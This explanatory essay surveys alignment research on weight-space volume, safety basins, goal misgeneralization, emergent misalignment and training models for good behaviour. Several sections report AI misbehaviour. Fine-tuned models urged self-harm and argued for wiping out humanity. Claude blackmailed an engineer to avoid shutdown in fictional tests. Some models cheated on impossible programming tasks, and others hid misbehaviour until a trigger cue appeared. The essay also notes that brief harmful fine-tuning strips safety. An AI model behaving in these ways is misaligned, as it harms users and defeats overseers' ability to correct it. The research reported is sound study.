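4. Weight each part of the region by the starting distribution. This keeps the answer finite even if some weights have no effect, such as those attached to a pixel that is always blank.

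The main difficulty is that a direction that extends twice as far counts 2^N times as much, so the average depends almost entirely on a few very long directions that random sampling nearly always misses. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample the flatter directions more often and correct for this in the average. This made their estimates much larger, which in this method means more accurate, but they don't know how close the estimates are to the true volumes.

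For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated chance of drawing the trained network at random is one in 10^360,000,000. Hitting a target that rare takes about 1.2 billion bits of information, or nearly 39 for each weight. Axe's lowest figure for part of β-lactamase was one in 10^77. Both figures cover only close relatives of a single solution, so the Pythia estimate leaves out different networks that would predict text just as well. Still, developers routinely train models like Pythia, so a tiny density is little evidence about whether training will succeed.

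Scherlis and Belrose also compared an ordinary image classifier of 3.4 million weights with a poisoned one. The poisoned network ended up with a smaller local volume, as the hypothesis predicts. Its volume was larger for much of training because the poison slowed its learning, but fell below the ordinary network's after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit. The final difference was visible even on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

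They hope such measurements could eventually reveal scheming or other hidden behaviour. A poisoned classifier is an easier case, though, because it has to store many arbitrary errors. A schemer that already plans well might need very little extra machinery, so its volume might be no smaller than an honest system's.

### When the largest region is not the best

Even if good networks occupy more volume than poisoned ones, the best networks may not occupy the most. Fan and colleagues trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. All three networks fit the 600 images in the smallest sample, and the one trained on all 60,000 does far better on new digits. Training on the 600 images alone never produces a network like that one. When Fan and colleagues measured volume using only the loss on those 600 images, the two networks trained on more data occupied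 much less volume than the network trained on the 600 alone.

Excellent solutions therefore exist from the beginning, but mediocre ones take up more volume. Adding data shrinks nearly every region, but the mediocre regions shrink faster, until a better one is the largest left. Fan and colleagues repeated the poisoning experiments on MNIST and on a set of small colour photographs. Poisoned networks nearly always had smaller volumes, often noticeably smaller even when only about 3% of the training examples were wrongly labelled.

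Results from two other tasks count against the hypothesis. In the spiral task and in arithmetic with remainders after division by 97, the networks reached by training had smaller volumes than some networks trained on more data. If training simply led to the largest region, it should have reached those other networks instead. Fan and colleagues reply that there may be many small regions like the ones training reached, with a larger total volume. This is possible, but their method can't establish the total because it measures one region at a time and follows only straight lines from its centre. They conclude that gradient descent is modestly biased towards larger volumes.

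If this is right, developers should worry less about how rare aligned systems are overall and more about which of the systems that fit the training data take up the most weight space. Those systems may be aligned or merely good at passing tests, and experiments with digits can't show which.

### Searching around pretrained weights

Developers who adapt a language model start from pretrained weights, so the relevant measure is one centred on those weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, define *solution density* as the chance that a small random change improves a model's score by at least a margin m:

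δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

Here θ is the pretrained weights, s is the score on a task, and ε is random noise added to every weight, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in these measurements.

Gan and Isola measured this for the Qwen2.5 family of language models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of changed models that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a total, the share rose from 8% to 60%. These figures include ties. If the noise had no effect, chance differences in the scores would put about half of the changed models at or above the original, so part of the rise may just mean that larger models tolerate noise better. However, the share that improved by at least 5% also rose steadily with size.

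Most of the improved models were specialists. Gan and Isola tested 500 random changes on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, and found that changes that helped with one task often hurt another. They think varied pretraining may produce this mixture of specialists. In a small experiment, they trained networks to continue curves. Random changes to an untrained network produced nothing useful. Random changes to a network trained on several kinds of curve produced a variety of plausible continuations, some close to the right one. A network trained only on straight lines continued them so well that random changes could not improve it.

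### RandOpt

Gan and Isola then used random guessing as a training method, which they call *RandOpt*. It makes 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, scores each copy on 200 training questions and keeps the best 50. Those 50 copies each answer a new question, and the most common answer becomes the final one. The method uses no gradients, and no copy depends on another's result.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights. GRPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method. Evolution strategies repeatedly try random changes to the weights and move the weights in the direction of the changes that score well. Gan and Isola gave each training method the same amount of computation.

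| Task | Original model | Original, voting over 50 answers | GRPO | RandOpt | Evolution strategies, voting over 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10.0 | 12.8 | 32.6 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| GSM8K | 79.8 | 82.5 | 83.2 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| Programming | 69.5 | 74.5 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| Chemistry | 38.5 | 43.2 | 49.7 | 42.3 | 39.8 |

RandOpt did much better than GRPO on Countdown but much worse on chemistry, where it also did slightly worse than a vote among the original model's answers. The comparison with GRPO is uneven because RandOpt used a vote, while the GRPO model answered each question only once. When evolution strategies also used a vote, they did slightly better than RandOpt on three of the four tasks.

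Keeping the best of 5,000 random draws supplies at most log2(5,000), or about 12, bits of selection. Hitting the region around Pythia 31M from random weights takes about 1.2 billion bits. Nearly all of the selection behind RandOpt's success must therefore come from pretraining. When Gan and Isola ran RandOpt on untrained networks, the scores stayed near zero. RandOpt also failed to improve GPT-2, an old model with only 0.1 billion weights.

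Much of the improvement was only in formatting. The GSM8K checker marks an answer wrong if it doesn't follow a required format, even if the number is right. Of the 1,319 test questions, RandOpt correctly answered 19.0% that the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3% that it had got wrong. Formatting thus accounts for about three-fifths of the newly correct answers. GRPO's gains also came largely from formatting.

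### How far the result extends

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, repeated the random search on 18 language models. For each model, they tried 300 random changes, kept the 20 that scored best, and tested those on new questions. On GSM8K, they found at least one real improvement in 12 of the 18 models. On average, 20% of the selected changes still helped on the new questions.

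The search did much worse on nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language, repeating the last word of the input or applying a letter cipher. It found an improvement for any of these in only eight models, and it found none for three of the behaviours.

The models could nearly always learn the behaviours through ordinary training. Gröger and colleagues show that training can often work by adding one fixed list of numbers to each layer's internal signals, whatever the input. Across 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, matching LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weight matrices. They take this as evidence that the pretrained model already has the ability and that training only needs to shift its internal signals in the right direction.

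They then measured how far they could turn the push away from its trained direction before it lost half its effect. For the nine behaviours, the typical limit was about 50 degrees, and the random search succeeded more often where the working region was wider. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, only about one direction in 10^117 lies within 50 degrees of a given direction. Random changes to weights don't produce evenly spread pushes, so this fraction isn't the search's chance of success. But it shows that a region can tolerate large errors and still have a negligible density, and gradient descent finds such regions without difficulty.

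Gan and Isola's result is therefore encouraging about pretrained weights as a starting point for search, but it doesn't show that aligned systems are common near them. A high score on a mathematics test is easier to recognise than alignment. If developers ran RandOpt with an alignment test, it would keep whichever copies passed, including any that passed for the wrong reasons.

### Why safety survives random changes

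Researchers have made similar measurements of one kind of safe behaviour, refusing harmful requests. A *safety basin* is a connected region of weight settings around an aligned model where this behaviour persists. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Peng and colleagues, who found in 2024 that safety stays almost constant up to the edge of the basin and then collapses.

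*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines such basins in different directions. For Qwen2.5-7B, it shows with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the model's safety score intact when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. Larger models had larger basins. The paper also uses gradient descent to look for the most damaging direction, and even the smallest step tested along it destroyed all the measured abilities, including safety.

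Ordinary fine-tuning falls between these extremes. When Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B towards a version that its developers had trained further, safety held up about as well as under random changes. Safety held over a shorter distance when they moved the model towards a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. After ten steps of training on harmful examples, the model lost its safety but kept its other abilities. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which one pass through Alpaca raised a model's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%, although nobody had chosen the data to cause harm.

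A theorem that Chen and colleagues apply shows how large the gap between random and directed steps can be. Suppose each weight receives random noise of standard deviation σ. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance d, the average safety score of the noisy model can fall by at most

d / (σ√(2π)).

For Qwen2.5-7B, the random noise has σ = 0.003, and the average score under it is at least 0.9 out of 1. The theorem's bound reaches 1, and so guarantees nothing, once the length d of a directed step is about 0.0075. Noise with σ = 0.003 across seven billion weights moves the model about 0.003 × √(7 × 10^9), or 250. The model therefore withstands random steps more than 30,000 times as long as the longest directed step the theorem covers. Most fine-tuning does far less damage than the theorem allows, but the random tests can't establish that.

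Robustness to random steps therefore doesn't imply robustness to directed ones. Gradient descent follows directions that random sampling would almost never pick, so it can find a region that random sampling would never hit, and it can also leave a region that extends in nearly every random direction.

### How harmless training can damage safety

It is easy to see why training on harmful examples moves a model in a dangerous direction, but less obvious why harmless data would. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a geometric explanation. They approximate the loss of safety after a small change Δ in the weights as

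½ΔᵀFΔ,

where F, the *Fisher information matrix*, records how sharply the model's probabilities for safe answers change in each direction. If only a few directions matter, a random step will almost entirely miss them. With a billion weights and 100 equally sensitive directions, only about one ten-millionth of the squared length of a random step lies along the sensitive directions. A step of the same length aimed along them would do ten million times as much damage.

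Fine-tuning on an unrelated task may start out almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, those in which changing the weights damages safety. Springer and colleagues argue that it later turns toward them, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose x is a harmless direction, y is a sensitive one, and the fine-tuning loss is ½(x − 1)² − cxy, where c is a positive constant. At the start, x and y are both 0 and the gradient points only along x, so training raises only x. Once x has grown, raising y also lowers the loss, so training raises y too. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2. If the damage to safety is ½λy², where λ is the sensitivity, it is about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16.

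Springer and colleagues call this damage inevitable when three conditions hold: safety depends on a few sensitive directions, training starts out nearly perpendicular to them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them. Their experiments on two small models support the first condition. When they trained all the weights, the datasets that did more harm also moved the model further along its sensitive directions, with one exception. This pattern did not hold for LoRA. They did not measure the bending, because the calculation takes too much compute for models of this size. Their theory plausibly explains why safety can fail suddenly after harmless training, but it does not prove that safety must fail.

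The choice of fine-tuning examples also affects safety. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on different selections of 3,000 examples from a harmless set of 15,000. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 2.1% of the time before fine-tuning and 12.7% after fine-tuning on a random selection. The rate was 18.4% after fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients and 5.8% after fine-tuning on examples with medium-sized gradients. The large-gradient examples also narrowed the safety basin most.

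Some aligned models can't withstand even random changes. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple noise in the weights or internal signals can substantially weaken safety. Storing the weights with less precision can have the same effect. This is consistent with Chen's results, because every basin has an edge, and how far away that edge is varies between models. In Mistral's 8-billion-weight model, for instance, Chen and colleagues found that the safety basin was much smaller than the basin for basic language ability.

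Developers may be able to widen these basins. Liu and colleagues add a short final stage of training that tests random changes to the weights and then moves the weights to where safety holds up better on average. When Chen and colleagues added noise to a small language model's weights throughout pretraining, the model lost less of its earlier ability during fine-tuning. A wider basin leaves more room for harmless updates, but the theorem's guarantee grows only in proportion to σ. Even if the basin around Qwen2.5-7B were ten times as wide, the guarantee would no longer hold after a directed step of length 0.075.

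## Experiments on which behaviour training selects when several fit the data

Training data *underdetermine* a system's behaviour when several behaviours fit the data and differ only in situations the data don't cover. Tests that resemble the training data can't distinguish these behaviours. To find out which one training selects, researchers train a system on data they know to be ambiguous, then put it in a situation where the behaviours lead to different actions.

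Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that earlier training can determine which of several values a model learns from the same data. They trained two copies of a small language model on the same conversations, which expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences fit a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all. Beforehand, one copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by love of America. After the cheese training, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

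### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the network still played skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

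The coin often lies on the network's path, so the network sometimes picks it up by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a replication with 100,000 training levels, the network got the coin in 59% of the test levels, only 3.6 percentage points more than accidental contact would explain.

Langosco and colleagues found that the network was much better at seeking the coin when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. In the terms of the earlier calculation, a level with the coin at the end supplies no bits of selection between the two goals, because both pass it. With 100,000 levels, all the selection would therefore come from the 2,000 with a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result. When the coin's position varied within the last fifth of each training level, the network learned to find coins anywhere.

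In CoinRun, a correct reward and thousands of varied levels still produced the wrong goal, and did so consistently when the researchers repeated the training from different random starts. That supports the pessimists, but optimists can correctly reply that a little data that distinguished the two goals largely fixed the problem. The fix requires someone to notice which two things the training data have confused, and it can take more than a little data. In another game, a mouse learned to run to the top right corner of a maze, where the cheese had always been. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese around within a region near that corner, the mouse still relied on the location until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner brings the mouse close to the cheese anyway, so such examples hardly penalise the wrong goal.

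Results from two further games suggest which goals training tends to produce. A network that had learned to reach a yellow line was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another network earned a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the network went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour goals that are simpler than the intended one or that provide more frequent feedback. Such a bias is very different from a uniform draw from all the goals that fit the training levels, which would give a different mistake each time.

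The researchers also looked for the goal inside the CoinRun system, which had one part that chose moves and another that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and a coin made no clear difference to it. But when they made the wall passable, the network ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. This supports Belrose and Pope's doubts about a separate "goal slot", at least for small networks like these.

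### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on narrow data can make it behave harmfully in unrelated contexts, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity, in reply to questions unrelated to programming. The training data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "do harm", and the model moved some way towards the broad one.

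The fine-tuned model still gave aligned answers most of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) point out that the original 20% rate of misaligned answers came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. Smaller models are more susceptible to other kinds of data, such as bad medical advice.

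Hardly anyone expected such a result. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a survey of experts failed to predict it.

### Why the broad solution wins

Soligo and colleagues (2026) asked why a model would learn to behave badly in general when its training data require bad behaviour in only one subject. They first fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

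Keeping the damage narrow proved surprisingly difficult. Adding good advice on other subjects did not help much, since broad misalignment still appeared when only a sixth of the data was bad. With one bad example to twelve good ones it disappeared, but by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. What worked was a penalty in the loss:

loss = (loss on bad medical advice) + λ × (KL divergence from the original model on other subjects).

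The second term penalises any change in how the model answers non-medical questions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. So a narrow solution exists, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions in three ways:

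- For *efficiency*, they multiplied the changes that fine-tuning had made to the model by a range of factors and recorded the training loss at each size. The broad solution reached a lower loss, typically with a smaller change.
- For *stability*, they replaced the learned change x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is noise at right angles to x, and raised ε. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster.
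- Finally, they took a model that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and went on training. It drifted back to the broad solution.

These results are consistent with the previous section's account, in which training favours solutions that are close to the pretrained weights and tolerate small errors.

Surprisingly, the broad solution does better even on the medical examples. One hypothesis is that a narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and incurs a high loss when it misclassifies one. The loss on an answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives it. Suppose a narrow model gives the bad answers in its training data a probability of 0.99 on nine questions, but misclassifies the tenth, about jaw pain, as dental and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.01. Its average loss is 0.47. A model that gives bad answers on any subject, and gives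 each of these ten a probability of 0.8, has a lower average loss of 0.22, although its average probability is also lower.

With a weaker penalty, the model sometimes appeared to have no broad misalignment, but the misalignment came back when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the model's learned changes. The model had learned the broad solution, and training had suppressed it just enough that the test questions did not detect it. A model can therefore pass such tests even though it has learned to be broadly misaligned.

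### Looking for a better solution with the same loss

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different training run could find a solution that fits the data as well but does less harm elsewhere. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with 29 *learning schedules*, which set how the step size changes during training. Some schedules repeatedly raised the step size again to move the model away from the solution it had reached. No schedule improved broad alignment while keeping training loss similar or lower. A few runs seemed to do slightly better, but the differences shrank as the researchers added evaluation questions, as they would if they were due to chance.

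This evidence comes from one model and one dataset, and the experiment varied only the step size. A narrow solution does exist, since Soligo's penalty produced one, but the results from the schedules suggest that developers are unlikely to find one by luck.

Stopping training early may be more useful. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models every few steps and found that most of the coding skill came before the misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, when it was not yet measurably more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, some saved version had at least 90% of the skill and no statistically significant misalignment. Zhang and colleagues usually found that misalignment grew as the training loss fell. Both results can be true if most of the misalignment comes with the last small reductions in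 loss. But a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, and early stopping worked somewhat less often for medical data.

### How far the rate depends on the judge

Nearly all these figures come from a second language model, the *judge*, which scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. By the usual convention, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers under slightly different rules in *Position*. The table shows the percentage they counted as misaligned.

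| Training data | Judge | Score used | If exactly 30 counts | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | GPT-4o mini | Likeliest score | 42.0 | 26.9 |
| Legal | GPT-4o mini | Weighted average | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4o mini | Likeliest score | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4o mini | Weighted average | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-5 mini | Likeliest score | 12.9 | 8.0 |

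The boundary matters so much because the judge often gives a score of exactly 30. Averaging all the scores it might have given, weighted by their probabilities, removes that problem, but the rate still depends on the judge.

The data on unpopular tastes consist of harmless statements of preference, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Yet the resulting 5.9% is higher than the 4.0% that another group had reported for a model trained on misaligned code. Some of what researchers call emergent misalignment may therefore be the ordinary weakening of safety training that can move a model out of its safety basin.

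The judge can also score other effects of fine-tuning as misalignment. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) fine-tuned a small model on fiction. When the model replied to serious questions with stories, the judge marked those answers as misaligned. The measured misalignment rates fell when they told the judge what the training data were and asked it to ignore such spillover. Betley replied that this problem matters more for comparing the strength of emergent misalignment between models than for establishing whether it exists.

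The direction of a change seems much more reliable than its size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests a treatment that reduces emergent misalignment, using cut-off scores from 20 to 40. Misalignment fell in at least 96% of runs at every cut-off, but the average fall ranged from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points.

It is also unclear how easily emergent misalignment can be reversed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers report that light fine-tuning easily reverses it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports rapid recovery after only a few good examples, but attributes most of it to a difference in response length. Once the lengths matched, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

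Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE that addresses several of these problems. It measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and leaves out questions on the subject of the training data. If a behaviour's rate was r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its score is

Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r),

which is the share of the remaining room for harm that fine-tuning used up. A rise from 10% to 55%, for example, gives 0.5.

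Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points of general ability, which may explain part of its score. Qwen's score may be near zero because its design is unusual and the fine-tuning method left much of the network unchanged. They trained each model only once on each dataset.

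For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the bad answers cause most of the effect in this benchmark, though harmless but odd data may have an effect elsewhere.

The older eight-question rate correlated fairly well with the overall size of the shift (0.84), but it often didn't show which behaviours had changed. Models trained on insecure code had an average rate of zero, although their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The label "broadly misaligned" therefore covers models that are misaligned in different ways.

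### Competing explanations

The OpenAI paper attributes emergent misalignment to a *persona*, a character the model learned to imitate from human writing. In most texts, someone who deliberately gives dangerous medical advice is bad in other ways too. Fine-tuning on bad advice may then strengthen the whole character, because this is easier than learning a new character who is bad only when giving medical advice. In support, the researchers found internal features linked to misaligned personas and could use them to steer the model's behaviour.

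Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, favour a simpler explanation, that the misbehaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal signals for the training prompts and for 822 test prompts, and measured how far each test prompt lay from the training average. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance rose. Changing the format of the data from advice to code, while keeping the same content, roughly halved the misalignment.

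They also found that the internal direction associated with misalignment differs between datasets. Removing a medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing an insecure-code model's direction from the same medical model raised the rate to 15.3%. Soligo's finding that different fine-tuned models converge on one direction therefore seems to hold among advice or chat datasets, but not between those and code.

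Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that there is no general evil persona, partly because models instructed to be evil show no relation between distance and harm, with an average correlation of −0.08. But the correlation was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another, so the average is weak evidence for a general difference. The two accounts are also compatible, since a persona could be more active on prompts that resemble the ones that elicited it.

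Neither account is consistent with a uniform draw over goals. Suppose the training data don't cover 20 questions, and a model can behave well or badly on each. All 2^20 combinations, about a million, fit the data. A model drawn uniformly from them would typically behave badly on about half the questions, and would almost never behave well on nearly all of them or badly on nearly all of them. Its behaviour on a question also wouldn't depend on how closely the question resembles the training data. Real training shifts related behaviours together, because pretraining has already connected them.

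This reduces the number of alternatives training selects from, so a good outcome depends much less on chance. It is not reassuring in itself, because a few thousand examples of bad advice were enough to move a well-behaved model towards the wrong group of behaviours.

### Whether good behaviour spreads as widely

If bad behaviour comes in connected groups, good behaviour may too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The improvement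 was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

In a stricter test, the extra conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 14% to 40%.

Two checks make these results more convincing. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model didn't improve significantly on any of the ten tests they examined, so the gains came from what they rewarded. The improved model refused more often, in 24% of alignment tests compared with 13%, but it still did better on the questions that both models answered.

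Good behaviour may also be harder to train away. The researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. A model without any reinforcement learning lost 0.36 points on a general misalignment test, while the model trained on good traits with reinforcement learning lost 0.08. The comparison can't show whether the good traits or reinforcement learning itself made the difference.

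However, good behaviour doesn't always spread to new situations. In fictional test scenarios, Claude had sometimes done things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. To stop this, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar scenarios. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to 3%. But training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate, broader set of measures. The researchers consider such training risky because it hides the misbehaviour in tests that would have revealed the problem.

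A much smaller set of conversations worked better. In these, the user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma, and Claude gave careful advice. Training on them matched the best result on the original test with about a twenty-eighth of the data and also improved the broader measures. *Model Spec Midtraining* reports a similar benefit from training on documents that explain the intended principles. When models were trained on such documents before the usual examples of good behaviour, misconduct in simulated office work fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another.

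One possible reason is that an example of good behaviour fits many motives, including a habit that applies only in that scenario, whereas an explanation rules some of them out. Still, there is probably no single good disposition that training can switch on. Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.11 between alignment tests across a range of OpenAI models.

### Systems that recognise training

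In all of these experiments, the wrong behaviour eventually became visible. Moving a few coins worked because networks lost reward when they ran past them. A schemer would collect every coin in training and still keep its other goal, so moving the coins would not remove that goal.

The experiments are more informative about the stage before a system can do this, when its goals still affect its score. Even for that stage, it is hard to predict how the results will change as models improve. Schreiber and Goldstein found more emergent misalignment in larger models. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and the two newest models in their study were the least affected.

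Jagadeesh and colleagues considered whether their model had only learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of their 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, which should look less like a test, and the model improved on 14 of them. The average gain was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 evaluations. They accept that awareness of being tested may still play a part.

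A model can pass a test and misbehave later without planning to deceive anyone. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some treatments for emergent misalignment only hid it. The treated models did well on standard evaluations but misbehaved again when a prompt contained the right cue. Researchers could find this misbehaviour because they knew the models' training data and could guess which cues to try.

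## What the history of engineering shows about trial and error

Engineers can rarely predict every way a new machine will fail. They build it, see what goes wrong and change the design, and this process has produced machines as reliable as the modern airliner. Many optimists expect AI to become safe in the same way. Whether that happens depends on how trial and error searches a vast space of designs, and on what happens when a trial fails.

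### How engineers narrow the search

Engineers seldom start from nothing. *Using structural diversity to measure the complexity of technologies* quotes a description of the car as a combination of the bicycle, the horse carriage and the internal combustion engine, all of which worked before anyone combined them. Arthur and Polak simulated this kind of development with logic gates, the basic parts of computer circuits. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), their simulation could produce complex circuits only by first producing simpler ones.

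Engineers also divide a problem into parts that they can test separately, just as Simon's burglar can solve the clicking lock one dial at a time. This helps much less if the best design for one part depends on the design of the others.

Finally, engineers learn from failures they survive. A part that breaks on a test bench does little harm, and the engineers know which design to drop.

### A model of trial and error

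McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, worked out how much the links between parts slow this process down. In their model, a technology has n parts, each with its own cost, and a change to any part affects d parts, counting itself. Each attempt at improvement has three steps:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Draw new random costs for that part and for the others it affects.
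3. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before. Otherwise, go back to the old ones.

With a single part and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t). It falls to 0.1 after nine attempts and to 0.01 after 99. Progress slows because a new attempt beats a cost of 0.1 one time in ten, but a cost of 0.01 only one time in a hundred.

Links between parts make improvements much rarer. Suppose every part has reached a cost of 0.1. A part that affects no others has a 10% chance of improving at each attempt. If a change affects two parts, the two new costs have to add up to less than 0.2, and the chance of that is 0.2²/2, or 2%. For three parts it is 0.45%, and for ten it is about one in 3.6 million.

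In the long run, cost falls in proportion to t^(−1/(γd)), where d is the number of parts that have to change together and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part, with γ equal to 1 for evenly spread costs. Search is slower when more parts have to change together, but the total number of parts doesn't appear in the exponent. A machine with 1,000 parts has a vastly larger design space than one with ten and takes longer to start improving quickly, but if d and γ are the same, both eventually follow the same curve.

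McNerney and colleagues compare this with measured *learning curves*, which show how the cost of a product falls as manufacturers make more of it. The cost typically falls by 20% each time total production doubles, so the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th. The model gives a 20% fall when γd is about 3.

| γd | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Cost after attempts double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 50% |
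| 2 | 4 times as many | 71% |
| 3 | 8 times as many | 79% |
| 10 | 1,024 times as many | 93% |

They also fit curves of this shape to the falling costs of coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors. The match only weakly supports the model, because γ is hard to measure separately. A figure of 80% could mean three linked parts that are easy to improve or one isolated part that is hard to improve. Total production is also only a proxy for the number of attempts, and real designers use what they know instead of drawing at random.

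Basnet and Magee (2017) tested the prediction about links more directly in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*. They studied 27 technologies whose performance improved by between 3% and 65% a year. They estimated how much the parts of each technology interfere with one another by counting how often its patents used six words that tend to signal interference. Technologies with lower counts tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which accounts for about a third of the variation in improvement rates. The measure is crude because the words also appear in patents for other reasons, but the result is in the direction the model predicts.

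Some technologies are easier to divide into independent parts than others for physical reasons. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney's argument that designers can isolate the components of a computer chip from one another because chips process information at very low power. Machines that handle a lot of power need parts that are matched to one another, and they produce side effects that designers have to control.

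Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that neural networks are hard to divide into parts that developers can change independently. Retraining a model to remove a fault may therefore disturb behaviour that the new loss doesn't measure.

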